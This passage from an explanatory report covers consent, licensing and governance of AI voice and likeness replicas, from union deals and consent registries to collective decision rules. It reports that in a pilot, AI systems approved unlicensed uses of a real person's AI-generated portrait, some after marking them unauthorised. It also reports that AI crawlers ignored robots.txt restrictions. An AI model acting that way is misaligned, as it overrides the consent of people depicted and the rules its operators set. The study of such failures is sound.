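The 8.6% who voted against the 2026 agreement are still bound by it. Some members reportedly disliked its four-year length because that is a long time in AI, according to the local news site Media City Groove. The studios had proposed the extra year for stability. A member who thought the replica terms would be out of date by 2028 can still refuse to license her own replica, but she cannot reopen the terms before 2030. This personal veto protects an outvoted member's own likeness fairly well, but it gives her hardly any protection on training or synthetic performers, because the agreement gives individuals nothing to refuse in those areas.

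People outside the union have no such protection. When an American actor agrees to have a replica of her voice speak German, the German actor who used to dub her loses the work. The 2027 rule gives the American a choice and perhaps a fee. The dubbing actor was not in the bargaining unit, and it would have been odd for SAG-AFTRA to bargain for him.

Performers outside a union sometimes benefit from its deal. Wiggin reports that after the American vote, Equity announced that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections". This made the American terms Equity's minimum for British performers, most of whom had no say in them. If some of those performers would have accepted weaker replica rules for more pay, the American deal made it harder for their negotiators to offer that trade.

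In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) groups data trusts, data cooperatives and Indigenous data regimes together and assesses them against principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lived fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. One principle is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. SAG-AFTRA meets it reasonably well if only its members count as affected, but badly if dubbing actors, film crews and audiences count too.

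A union should not be expected to represent everyone with a stake in a deal. Actors formed theirs to win better pay from studios, and it would not last long if audiences could vote on actors' wages. But a developer that presents one union's agreement as approval from "the creative community" is treating the most organised group of stakeholders as if it were all of them.

### Collective bargaining over data, and the antitrust objection

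Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to bargain collectively with AI companies over the information that goes into AI systems. They start from the old economic problem that information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Until now, copyright, secrecy and the effort of extracting insights from a mass of documents have kept the price up. AI removes much of that effort, so more of the value goes to whoever has the computing power to exploit the information, and people have less reason to produce it.

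They propose that trusted organisations, each representing a large group, negotiate reporting requirements, future payments and limits on how AI companies use the data. They argue that ordinary regulation would be too slow and too vulnerable to lobbying by AI companies, and that openly released models do not solve the problem if only the rich can afford to run them well. They also claim that companies would benefit, because people supply better data when they have a stake in the result.

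The paper argues for such a body but doesn't test one, though its argument fits the economics of data markets well. One narrator's refusal barely affects Alibaba, but a body that could withhold a million hours of speech would have a fifth of the Qwen Team's training recordings to bargain with. It would also address the sisters' problem, since a buyer couldn't offer either sister $20 on the assumption that the other had sold.

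When competitors negotiate a price together, they can be acting as a cartel. US antitrust law exempts unions of employees, including most actors on a film set, but the exemption generally doesn't cover freelancers. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had represented poor defendants as independent practitioners and had jointly stopped taking cases until the city raised their fees. The Court treated this as price-fixing even though the fees were low and the cause was sympathetic. If Lehrman and Sage had agreed with other voice actors on Fiverr to charge at least $5,000 for any recording used in AI, they could have broken the law, while Lovo was free to approach them one at a time.

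Vincent and colleagues ask the antitrust authorities to issue "safe harbor" rules stating which joint ventures are lawful, and suggest that US states could provide some protection themselves. Congress set a precedent in 1922 when it exempted farmers' cooperatives from antitrust law. Songwriters have also licensed their music collectively for over a century through societies such as ASCAP, which has operated under a court decree since 1941. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat blanket music licences as automatically illegal, partly because broadcasters could still deal with individual composers. A voice society could copy that arrangement, offering AI companies one licence for thousands of voices while letting members make their own deals. But a newcomer could then still undercut the society by selling her voice separately for $999.

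There are reasons to worry about cartels apart from the legal rule. Higher data prices hurt small developers most, because they can't spread the cost over a billion users, so collective bargaining could strengthen the large companies it is meant to restrain. A successful narrators' cartel might also have made the voice clone that read the Patricks' daughter's novel too expensive for them. And the organisation that negotiates for its members may keep the money, as publishers and platforms often do when they sell training data.

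These concerns are a reason to attach conditions to any exemption, but they don't seem a good reason to forbid freelancers from bargaining collectively when the buyers include some of the largest companies in the world. For instance, the bargaining body could be required to publish how it divides the money, admit anyone in the trade, and let members refuse particular uses. SAG-AFTRA's members already have that last right for their replicas. A freelance narrator has it too, but only if she can afford to turn the work down.

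## Carrying consent into a running AI system, and withdrawing it

A narrator's refusal of a recording job holds because the recording can't be made without her. If she refuses to be cloned, or allows it only for audiobooks, her decision holds only if whoever runs the AI system learns of it and follows it. Likewise, a union clause that limits a replica to one television series doesn't stop a stranger from cloning the actor's voice with a speech model and a clip.

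### Where a condition can take effect

Hutiri and colleagues identify training, generation and distribution as the stages of an AI system's life when a person's conditions could have some effect.

In training, a developer uses recordings or pictures to build a model. A singer can agree to this or refuse, but once she has agreed, she cannot directly control who uses the model, for what, or for how long. She has to trust the developer to keep its word indefinitely, and she will struggle to check that it does because developers publish little about their training data. Paul Lehrman's condition, "research purposes only", was clear, but he says he learned that Lovo had broken it when he heard a podcast.

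Generation offers much finer control. A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request, so it can decide each one separately, allowing an audiobook and refusing a political advertisement. But when a model can be downloaded, as the Qwen Team's speech models can, anyone can run it with no check.

Once a song is distributed, control passes to other companies. A service can ask a user where he plans to publish a song and refuse if the singer has ruled out that platform, but he may publish it there anyway, and then she needs the platform's help.

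Most public debate has been about training. Hutiri and colleagues think generation is the neglected opportunity and have designed a system for it.

### Looking up permission before generating

The design has two AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks) and a database.

1. A user types a request in ordinary words. The User Intent Agent picks out the particular works and people it refers to and what the user wants done with them.
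2. The Opt-in Agent works out whether anyone holds rights in those works or people, and sends a query to the Consent Registry.
3. The registry returns the conditions that each rights holder has entered.
4. The Opt-in Agent compares the request with the conditions. It unlocks generation only if all of them hold.
5. If they don't, the User Intent Agent tells the user and suggests a request that would pass. If they do, the system logs the output and any later downloads, so that the rights holder gets credit and payment.

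In the worked example, a user asks for a song made from "Rolling in the Deep" with Grimes's voice. The User Intent Agent extracts two entities, the song and the singer. The registry has no entry for the song. Grimes's entry permits users to generate with her voice and to combine it with their own original material. The request fails the check because it would use her voice to transform an existing recording, which her entry doesn't permit. The system then steers the user towards uploading a song of their own.

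The request would have failed anyway because "Rolling in the Deep" has no registry entry, and this design treats any work or person absent from the registry as off limits. Even if the song's owners had registered and given everyone permission, Grimes's own terms would still have ruled out the request.

The registry would also store changes and withdrawals, and it would let people set an expiry date and see who had asked about them. That last feature could be the most useful for finding out what people want. A singer who learns that 4,000 people asked for lullabies in her voice may decide to allow lullabies, a use she had never considered.

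Hutiri and colleagues write that nobody has established how accurately such a system could verify requests, that users may try to trick it, and that it is unclear who should run the database. They work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns one of the largest record labels, and a rule that bars everything by default suits a label well. The rule would also block some satire, because the Senate bill would let a satirist parody a politician without permission, but a service built this way would refuse the request unless somebody added an exception.

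A more basic problem is that the lookup needs a name. The design assumes that uploaded material belongs to the user and that consent exists for it. If a man uploads three seconds of his ex-wife's voice and calls it "my recording", the system has no name to look up. The Human Consent Registry wouldn't help, because its entries identify people by name and web page, not by voice.

A registry could store voice samples, but matching against a large one produces many mistakes. Suppose it holds a million voices and the software wrongly matches two different speakers once in 100,000 comparisons. Each uploaded clip would then produce about ten false matches on average, and nearly every honest user would be matched to a stranger who had refused. Asking the uploader to read a random sentence aloud and comparing that with the clip, as some cloning services already do, is much easier. It takes one comparison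 instead of a million, but only shows that the speaker is present. A registry would still be useful for a publisher with a licence from an absent narrator.

### Ren's five controls

Even if the lookup returns the right record, the system still has to act on it correctly. Ren argues that permission should travel with a likeness as a set of continuing controls, and defines five, each with a test an outsider could run.

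| Control | What it requires of a narrator's clone | Result in Ren's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every use matches the purpose, channel, period and form she allowed | No approvals in 60 requests outside the licensed purpose |
| Provenance | People can trace a file to its origin, and nobody treats that history as permission | 13 wrongful approvals in 60 requests with a history but no licence |
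| Attribution | Listeners learn that the voice is AI-made and whose rights are involved | Not tested |
| Settlement | The record of uses matches the price and the payment | Not tested |
| Revocation | Requests fail after she withdraws | No approvals in 60 requests with a withdrawn licence |

Settlement would matter most to people paid by use, like the voice owners at ElevenLabs, who otherwise have to trust the company's count.

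### One face and five AI systems

The November 2026 pilot used one consenting person, Ren, and five AI systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen Chat and Kimi. In each of 1,014 runs, a system received a picture of Ren and a request from the marketing team of a made-up company. The company wanted the picture for a conference programme or a paid skincare advertisement. Most prompts also contained a short licence record.

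In the first experiment, most runs included a rule that using a real person's likeness requires a valid authorisation from that person covering the stated purpose at that time. The system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. All five systems did this almost perfectly. They allowed all 60 licensed requests in the main set of runs, and approved none of the 540 unlicensed ones across the whole experiment, including in runs in Chinese and runs in which the requester claimed that Ren had agreed verbally.

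The systems differed when there was no licence record or only a verbal claim. ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 such runs and Claude in 12, while the other three mostly blocked the request. Both responses protect the person, but only a request for verification might lead somebody to ask her.

Ren also ran a version without the rule, in which the systems had to write a brief and a caption for the advertisement. They complied in 12 of 75 unauthorised cases. ChatGPT accounted for nine of the 12 and added a warning about the licence each time, though a warning does little once the brief is written. All 12 cases involved a missing record, a licence for something else, or a verbal claim. No system complied when the record showed a refusal or a withdrawal, so recording a refusal or withdrawal protected Ren better than having no record, at least in these systems.

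The most interesting failure came in the second experiment, when Ren kept the rule in place and added a provenance record, a note of where the image came from. Without a licence, the systems approved 0 of 29 requests when there was no provenance record, 5 of 30 when there was one, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as copyright holder of the image file.

All 13 approvals involved the same picture, a portrait of Ren that ChatGPT had generated from a photograph. Each time, the system reasoned that the rule did not apply because an AI-generated image showed no real person. In nine of the 13, the system had read the licence record correctly and marked the request as not authorised, but approved it anyway. In the terms used earlier, the systems mistook a digital replica for a synthetic performer.

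This is awkward because lawmakers in Europe and New York want more AI labels, and a label meant to warn viewers could make an automated reviewer more likely to approve a copy of a real person. Ren proposes stating in the policy that it covers AI-generated pictures of identifiable people, and settling whose likeness an image shows before considering how it was made. The pilot did not test that wording, though it would be easy to test. Even without it, the systems approved none of the 30 requests that came with both a provenance record and an explicit refusal.

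The pilot had one subject and one AI-generated portrait, and Ren ran each combination only three times, so 5 in 30 shows that the error exists but not how common it is. The licences were text in the prompt, which the systems accepted without checking. The systems made decisions or wrote briefs but did not generate any pictures or sound. One person did the final coding of the answers in the runs without a rule. Ren has a commercial project on licensed AI use of artists' likenesses with Volcengine, the cloud company of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and reports that the project did not determine the results.

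Even if the 540 runs had been independent, a true error rate of about 0.5% could have produced no errors, and the runs reused the same few images and prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million unlicensed requests would wrongly approve 5,000 of them. Still, reading a clear record seems easier than getting the record to the system or working out whom a picture shows.

### Whether AI companies check

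The Human Consent Foundation describes a final step in which AI systems and platforms check its registry before using anyone's identity. No large AI company appears to have announced that it checks the registry. The foundation's published list of supporters contains actors, directors, a talent agency and a musicians' coalition, but no AI developer.

Nothing requires companies to check the registry. Venable expects responsible ones to do so to protect their reputations, and thinks the Senate bill, if it passed, could give them more reason to. Ignoring a free public registry might then count as evidence that a company had deliberately avoided learning that a use was unauthorised. For now, an entry is mainly useful as dated proof of what a person wanted.

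The best evidence of how companies treat voluntary signals comes from websites. A site can publish a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may copy. According to The Verge Today's *Rsl media human consent standard* (2026), AI systems can also use robots.txt to find the consent standard, then check the person's declaration against the registry. A crawler that never opens the file would miss the pointer to the standard.

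Many crawlers never check a site's robots.txt file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that seven large companies' crawlers obeyed the file and that ByteDance's Bytespider did not. It also tested 23 crawlers that work for third parties, and most never fetched the file. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tracked 130 bots on 36 websites for 40 days while varying the rules. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. If companies treat likeness registries the same way, they will be least likely to respect the strongest objections.

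Companies also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. According to the trade publication PPC Land, OpenAI says the file may not apply when ChatGPT opens a page because a user asked a question. Perplexity takes the same view, while Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect the file. OpenAI's reasoning is that the user, not the company, started the action. Companies could apply the same reasoning to likenesses, because users start almost every request for a replica.

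The measured behaviour of AI bots is less clear than the stated policies. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots. ChatGPT's page fetcher reached forbidden pages on about half of the European sites that had named it. Claude's did so on 9% of sites in Europe and 26% in North America, despite Anthropic's policy. These figures are weak evidence because TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem and some bots falsely use other bots' names.

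Blocking crawlers works better than asking them to stay away. Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors, can refuse to deliver a page to a crawler. But nobody can block access to a voice that is already on YouTube.

### Who wrote the signal

A company might defend ignoring a signal by arguing that the signal doesn't express anybody's choice. Yahoo made this argument about Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow users around the web. In 2012 Microsoft turned the setting on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer. Yahoo announced that it would ignore the setting from that browser because Microsoft, not the user, had chosen it, and Do Not Track never recovered.

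The objection has some force for opt-outs from AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Depending on the country, 0.7% to 3.8% of sites opted out. The default settings of platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic, compared with 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany. On platforms that opted their customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. Lawenda calls the result *delegated consent*, a signal that an intermediary sets on its users' behalf.

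Most Czech opt-outs are therefore weak evidence of what Czech site owners want. They are even weaker evidence of what the people pictured on the sites want, since those people usually cannot edit robots.txt. An actor whose headshot appears on a theatre's website depends on the theatre to opt out, and the theatre depends on whoever built its site.

A registry is harder to dismiss when people verify their identity and choose for themselves. But The Next Web reports that agents, guilds and managers can also register people through an approved route, and Venable advises talent representatives to consider contract terms that require registration on their clients' behalf. If an agency enters 3,000 clients as "prohibited" in one afternoon, the entries may reflect its negotiating policy rather than each client's opinion. A developer should still obey them, since the agency has authority to speak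 for its clients, but should be cautious about counting them as 3,000 individual preferences.

European law does make some signals binding. Companies may copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. The European Commission consulted on acceptable technical formats in the winter of 2025–26 but had published no list by October 2026. An internet working group is struggling to agree on a format, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Courts are also unsure what counts as a reservation. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. These rules protect copyright works but not faces or voices, so a narrator whose publisher owns her recordings may have nothing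 to reserve.

In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly RSL, the group behind the older web standard on which the consent registry builds. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee linked to revenue and can use publishers' pages in its AI search engine. But a company gets nothing for honouring a "prohibited" setting for a person's face, so a market of this kind gives companies a reason to look up the people who might say yes and hardly any reason to look up the rest.

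### Withdrawing a licence

Suppose a narrator has licensed a clone of her voice to a voice library, and a year later she wants to stop. How quickly each use of her voice can end depends on what stage that use has reached.

| Use of her voice | When it can stop | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| New speech from the library's own service | Within seconds or hours | How often the service rechecks her permission |
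| New speech for existing customers | At the end of the notice period | Her contract |
| Audiobooks already on sale | When the publisher agrees or its rights run out | Law and contract usually protect finished works |
| Copies on other people's devices | Possibly never | Nobody knows where they all are |
| A general model trained on her recordings | When the company retrains without them | Cost |
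| A model that strangers have downloaded | Never | The company cannot reach it |

Hutiri and colleagues' design would query the registry for every request, so a withdrawal would take effect at the next one. A busy service might prefer to store the answer for a while, which would delay the effect of a withdrawal. *ERC-8356*, a proposal to record data permissions on the Ethereum blockchain, criticises a genetic data-sharing scheme for allowing such delays. In that scheme, a database may recheck a researcher's permission at most once an hour, and whoever issues the permission need not provide any way to revoke it. If a voice library rechecked hourly and customers made 2,000 clips an hour with one voice, they could make up to 2,000 clips after consent was withdrawn.

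An hour is short compared with the notice period, which can be as long as two years at ElevenLabs. Customers have a fair case for some notice, since a hospital that has built its phone menus around a voice needs time to replace it. But the same notice period also applies to people who find their clone selling fake medicine. A contract could easily require long notice for ordinary changes of mind and immediate removal from any customer who breaks the rules.

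Withdrawing consent is a harder question for finished works. The Senate bill would let companies keep selling them after the licence ends, which seems right for most works. An actor can't withdraw her performance from a film ten years later, and no studio would finance one if she could. A finished recording also contains only sentences the licence covered when the publisher made it, whereas a live clone can speak new ones every day. The rule looks worse for the short advertisements that upset Simon Lee. They cost almost nothing to replace, and he had never seen them before they came out.

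Narrativ's performers can withdraw more fully, since the company must delete their replicas when they leave. Easy withdrawal also makes the original consent more informative. People who have heard their clone at work for a year know far more about it than they did when they signed. If 1,000 voice owners could leave at any time without losing money and 950 stayed, that would be much better evidence of contentment than the 1,000 signatures. If leaving took two years, their staying would be very weak evidence that they were content.

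### Removing a person from a model

Whether a company can delete someone's voice depends on where the system stores it. In the Qwen Team's design, a clone consists of a short clip and a list of numbers computed from it. A company can quickly erase both without changing the general speech model. Some services instead adjust a copy of the model to one speaker, and they can erase that copy. Fully deleting a licensed clone from a company's own servers is therefore technically easy, but the narrator has to trust the company to do it.

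Withdrawing consent is much harder if her recordings helped to train the general model. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, and no particular group of them holds her voice. Hutiri and colleagues write that an opt-out is ineffective once a model has absorbed the work. The problem spreads because developers train newer models on the output of older ones, and by the second or third generation nobody can trace whose work was used.

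Deleting her recordings and retraining the model from scratch is certain to remove their influence, but the company would repeat the whole cost of training to remove a tiny fraction of the data. A technique from 2021 reduces the cost by splitting the data into, say, 100 portions and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one. But 100 small models that vote on an answer are a poor substitute for one large model that generates speech.

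Researchers have therefore tried to make a trained model forget without retraining it, an approach called machine unlearning. The results are unreliable. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, presented in 2025, tested language models that had supposedly forgotten certain texts. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the model still retained 21% of the forgotten material on average. Rounding off the numbers that make up the models, which people routinely do to run a model on cheaper hardware, raised the figure to 83%. The unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding mostly undid it. Other researchers have recovered celebrities' faces from image models after an erasure method had apparently removed them.

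A speech model can also clone the voices of people who were never in its training data. Retraining without the narrator's recordings would respect her wish not to contribute to the model, but anyone with a clip of her voice could still use the new model to imitate her. A person might object to contributing without objecting to being imitated, or the reverse.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes a way to train a speech model not to imitate chosen speakers. When someone supplies a clip of one of these speakers, the model says the requested words in a different voice, which varies from one attempt to the next. In the experiments, the model stopped imitating the chosen speakers and still produced good speech in other voices. This is probably the closest anyone has come to building a person's refusal into a voice model. But the developer needs recordings of everyone who refuses, so a person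 who wants nothing to do with a voice company has to send it her voice. The developer also has to repeat the process as more people refuse, and it can't update copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

A cruder remedy is for a regulator to order the whole model deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos, along with the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Deleting a model removes everyone's contribution, including that of users who didn't mind. This penalty is workable for a small company with a few models, but regulators would hesitate to order the deletion of a model with hundreds of millions of users because one narrator had changed her mind.

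Permission to train a general model is therefore close to irreversible, while permission to run a clone can be reversed, and one form can easily ask for both. If the form says that a narrator may withdraw at any time, the company can honor that for the clone, but it would have to rebuild its model to honor it for the training.

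## Decisions that individual consent cannot settle

A company can respect one narrator's refusal to be cloned without changing what it does with anybody else's voice. If it asks 100 narrators and 30 agree, it can clone those 30 and not the other 70, and all 100 get what they chose. But if the same 100 people split 30 to 70 over whether their local radio station should let synthetic voices read the news, the station will either do it or not, and some of them will get an outcome they opposed.

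### Divisible and shared decisions

A decision is *divisible* if people who disagree can all have their way at once, and *shared* if one outcome has to apply to everyone. Whether a company copies a particular person's voice is mostly divisible, although a colleague may lose work because of the copy. How an AI assistant answers questions about abortion is shared, at least while everyone uses the same assistant.

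Designers can sometimes turn a shared decision into an individual one. A news app, for example, could let each listener choose between human and synthetic readers. But some objections concern what other people hear. A listener who thinks synthetic newsreaders will weaken public trust in the news gains little from switching them off on her own phone. Somebody also has to decide for everyone whether the app should offer the choice at all.

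### Vetoes and majorities

If the radio station needed consent from each of the 100 people, any one of them could stop it from using synthetic voices. Even very broad acceptance would usually not be enough. If each person independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, all 100 would agree about 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 would all agree about once in 23,000 attempts.

When a narrator refuses to be cloned, things stay as they were, and nobody else has much reason to complain. A shared decision may have no default that everyone accepts. An assistant has to do something when a user asks about abortion, and some users would object even if it declined to answer. If every possible policy has at least one objector, a unanimity rule permits none of them. At the radio station, a single veto would impose human-only news on listeners who never agreed to it and who wanted the overnight bulletins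 that a synthetic voice would make affordable.

The station could instead go ahead if 60 of the 100 people agree. This would allow a decision, but up to 40 people would get something they had refused. That is acceptable for some decisions, such as a town's vote on a speed limit, but not for others, such as a vote by a woman's neighbours to let a stranger into her home. A fair vote can give the losers good reason to accept the result, but it does not mean they agreed, so a developer who says "the public consented" after a 60% vote is wrongly including the 40% who refused.

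### A formal model of collective consent

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, use social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, to ask which options a society should consent to. In their model, each person scores every option and marks as acceptable those that reach her own cut-off. A rule then turns everyone's answers into a list of permitted options. The list may contain every option, a few, or none, and somebody else chooses from it later. The model is therefore better suited to deciding what an AI system may do than what it should do on a given occasion.

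The paper gives three reasons for keeping an option off the list:

- *Sufficient support*: too few people accept it.
- *Minority protection*: it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority that objects strongly.
- *Decisively better options*: for instance, everybody accepts some other option, so there is little excuse for one that some people refuse.

The simplest rule is a threshold, which permits every option that at least a fixed share of people accept. Unanimity is a threshold of 100%. A threshold is easy to explain, but it does not account for how strongly people object or what they would prefer instead.

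The *disapproval veto core* does take account of this. It adapts an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. A group can block an option if everyone in the group refuses it and they all agree that enough of the other options are better. The larger the group, the fewer better options it needs to agree on. If *s* of the *n* people are in the group, the condition is:

share of options that everyone in the group prefers > 1 − *s*/*n*

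A group of 40 in 100 people can rule out an option only if they agree that more than 60% of the options are better. In effect, they can rule out up to the 40% of options they consider worst.

### Five listeners

Suppose the radio station has three options. People could read all the news ("Human"), a synthetic voice could read only the weather and traffic ("Mixed"), or a synthetic voice could read everything ("Synthetic"). Five listeners rank the options and say which they accept.

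| Listener | Best | Middle | Worst | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | Synthetic | Mixed | Human | Synthetic, Mixed |
| Nurse | Synthetic | Mixed | Human | Synthetic, Mixed |
| Student | Synthetic | Human | Mixed | Synthetic |
| Newsreader | Human | Mixed | Synthetic | Human |
| Teacher | Human | Mixed | Synthetic | Human, Mixed |

If a majority must accept an option, Mixed and Synthetic both pass with three acceptances out of five, and Human fails with two. So the station would be allowed to have a synthetic voice read everything.

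Under the veto core, two people out of five can block an option only if they agree that more than 60% of the options are better than it. With three options, that means both of the others, so two people can block an option if they both refuse it and rank it last. The newsreader and the teacher block Synthetic, and the commuter and the nurse block Human. The student and the newsreader both refuse Mixed and prefer Human to it, but only the student also prefers Synthetic to Mixed, so they cannot block it. Mixed is the only option left.

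Mixed and Synthetic have the same support, three to two, so no threshold can separate them. The veto core separates them because the opponents of Synthetic agree that both alternatives would be better, while the opponents of Mixed do not.

The veto core also rules out Human, which may be what the station does now. When the narrator refuses a voice licence, her situation stays the same, but in this model people can also block the status quo. The student and the newsreader end up with the only arrangement they both refused.

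The veto core can permit an option that hardly anyone accepts if the option's opponents are divided enough, a weakness that the example does not show. Dong and colleagues tested it on nine surveys about real political elections. In the median survey, the least popular candidate it permitted had the approval of 4% of respondents.

Their remedy, the *approval-weighted veto core*, divides the size of the objecting group by the number of people who accept the option, instead of by the total number of people. The newsreader and the teacher then count as 67% (two against three) instead of 40% (two out of five). They prove that every option on the resulting list has the support of at least half the people, while minorities keep some power to block.

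| Size of a united minority, out of 100 | Majority threshold | Veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10% | 11% |
| 20 | None | 20% | 25% |
| 40 | None | 40% | 67% |

The figures show what share of the options the minority can rule out, regardless of what everyone else says. In the radio example, the weighted rule gives the same answer as the plain one. A further step compares options in pairs. When there are options that everybody accepts, this step removes all the others.

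Concern for minorities may be a reason for developers to adopt the weighted rule, but the protection depends on who writes the list of options. Suppose the station adds a fourth option, in which a synthetic voice sings the news, and all five listeners refuse it and rank it last. The newsreader and the teacher now prefer only two of the four options, or 50%, to Synthetic. Without the weights they need 60% to block it, so they no longer can. Under the weighted rule the station would have to add three such options, which is harder to do unnoticed but still possible.

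This problem is hard to avoid. Dong and colleagues prove that, given a few basic conditions such as treating all voters alike, threshold rules are the only ones that evaluate each option independently of the others. Whether the veto cores permit an option therefore depends on what else is on the list. Dong and colleagues also assume that people report their views honestly, and leave open how well the rules would work if people did not.

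The rules give different results on real answers. One of the paper's five datasets is CoVal, from OpenAI, in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 175 of 319 cases, everyone accepted at least one response. A unanimity rule would have permitted no response in the other 144, or 45%. In 50 cases, the majority threshold permitted a response that a united minority could have blocked under the veto core. In 52, the plain veto core permitted a response that most people rejected. The weighted rule did neither. Flagging was optional, so people who did not bother to flag anything may have been counted as accepting everything.

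### What 1,500 people wanted from AI

How often a developer needs rules like these depends on how much people disagree and whether their disagreements are divisible. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries. Each participant wrote a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave, and the researchers sorted the answers by the values they mentioned.

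Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49%, followed by friendliness and helpfulness at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side so that they could judge for themselves, and some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular. An assistant that always gave the expert consensus would please the people who trust experts and probably annoy many of the rest.

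People openly disagreed about two values. About 15% mentioned human-like behaviour, and of those, 57% wanted it and 33% did not. About 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or do, and of those, 65% were in favour and 23% against. The rest of each group had mixed feelings.

The disagreements over human-like behaviour and guardrails look similar in the figures, but a developer could settle much of the first with a setting that gives one user a chatty companion and another a dry tool. Settings could settle only part of the disagreement over guardrails. Some participants complained that an AI had flagged their own fiction, and a setting could fix that. But another participant wrote "Don't help terrorists", and would hardly be content if only their own assistant refused.

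Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", under which users can adjust a model as long as they do not break the community's rules. This seems right, and it shows the limit of individual choice, since the bounds apply to everyone and users cannot each set their own.

The percentages are rough. Two people who separately sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. Participants typically spent 13 minutes on about 20 questions, and they may have left out values they take for granted. So the 49% does not mean that half the participants are indifferent to the truth.

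### Ratings, surveys and written principles

Developers already learn what people want in other ways, most commonly by paying people to compare two responses and say which is better. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that this model scores highly. A rater who rejects a response therefore shifts the training slightly but cannot rule anything out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison also does not show why the rater chose as she did, how much she cared, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public.

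People's choices can even conflict with what they say they value. The same researchers checked 50 of PRISM's conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained an error. Twice, the user picked the response with the most errors. The sample is tiny and the models are now old, but it shows how a developer could make a model less truthful by following the choices of people who want the truth.

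Asking people to explain their choices helps show what they value. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, where 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six options and could explain their choices. Someone who supports a subsidy for solar panels may want to protect the climate or to save money, and the points alone do not show which. When choices and explanations conflicted, giving priority to the explanations brought estimates of people's values closer to human judges' assessments.

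Some developers also train models on a written list of principles, sometimes called a constitution, which the public could help write. In the best-known attempt at this, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later added one of the principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards public participation in such a list, and they note that this one included only Americans.

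Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose that "consent assemblies" decide on the public's behalf whether to consent to a use of data such as AI training, and on what conditions. Each assembly would be a randomly chosen panel that resembles the population, and it would hear from different sides and discuss the use before deciding. They argue that companies often cannot ask everyone affected, and that one person's data reveal things about others. They design such an assembly but do not test one. Dong and colleagues suggest that rules like their own could settle the matter when a panel cannot agree.

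| Method | Who answers | The question | What a no does | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence offer | The person whose likeness a company wants | May we do this with your likeness, for this fee? | Bars the use, if the company and the law respect it | Everyone else the use affects |
| Ratings for training | Paid raters, often crowdworkers | Which of these responses is better? | Shifts an average slightly | Most users, and people who are not users |
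| Survey | A sample of the public | What do you think of this? | Nothing, unless the developer decides to act on it | People who do not respond, and views the questions leave out |
| Public input to principles | Volunteers or a recruited sample | Which principles should the AI follow? | May keep a principle off the list, which the developer need not use | So far, nearly everyone outside the United States |
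| Consent assembly | A random panel | Should we allow this, and on what conditions? | Blocks the use, if the law or the developer gives the panel that power | Very small groups |

The gap in the last row could matter a great deal for voice cloning. If one person in 10,000 is a voice actor, a random panel of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one. Organisers could reserve seats for actors or call them as witnesses. An actors' union has the opposite gap because it hears from actors but not audiences.

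A licence offer is the only method in the table that normally lets one person's refusal stop something, because the decision can be made separately for each person. For shared decisions, a developer could still promise in advance to respect the result of a survey or a panel, and publish the rule it will use. People's answers would then limit what the developer can do, not just inform it.

### AI models of real people

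Some companies now sell a way to avoid the burden of asking people questions. They build a *simulated respondent*, an AI model that predicts how a particular person would answer, and question it instead. This looks like a natural extension of voice licensing, because a person could license her simulated judgement just as she could her simulated voice.

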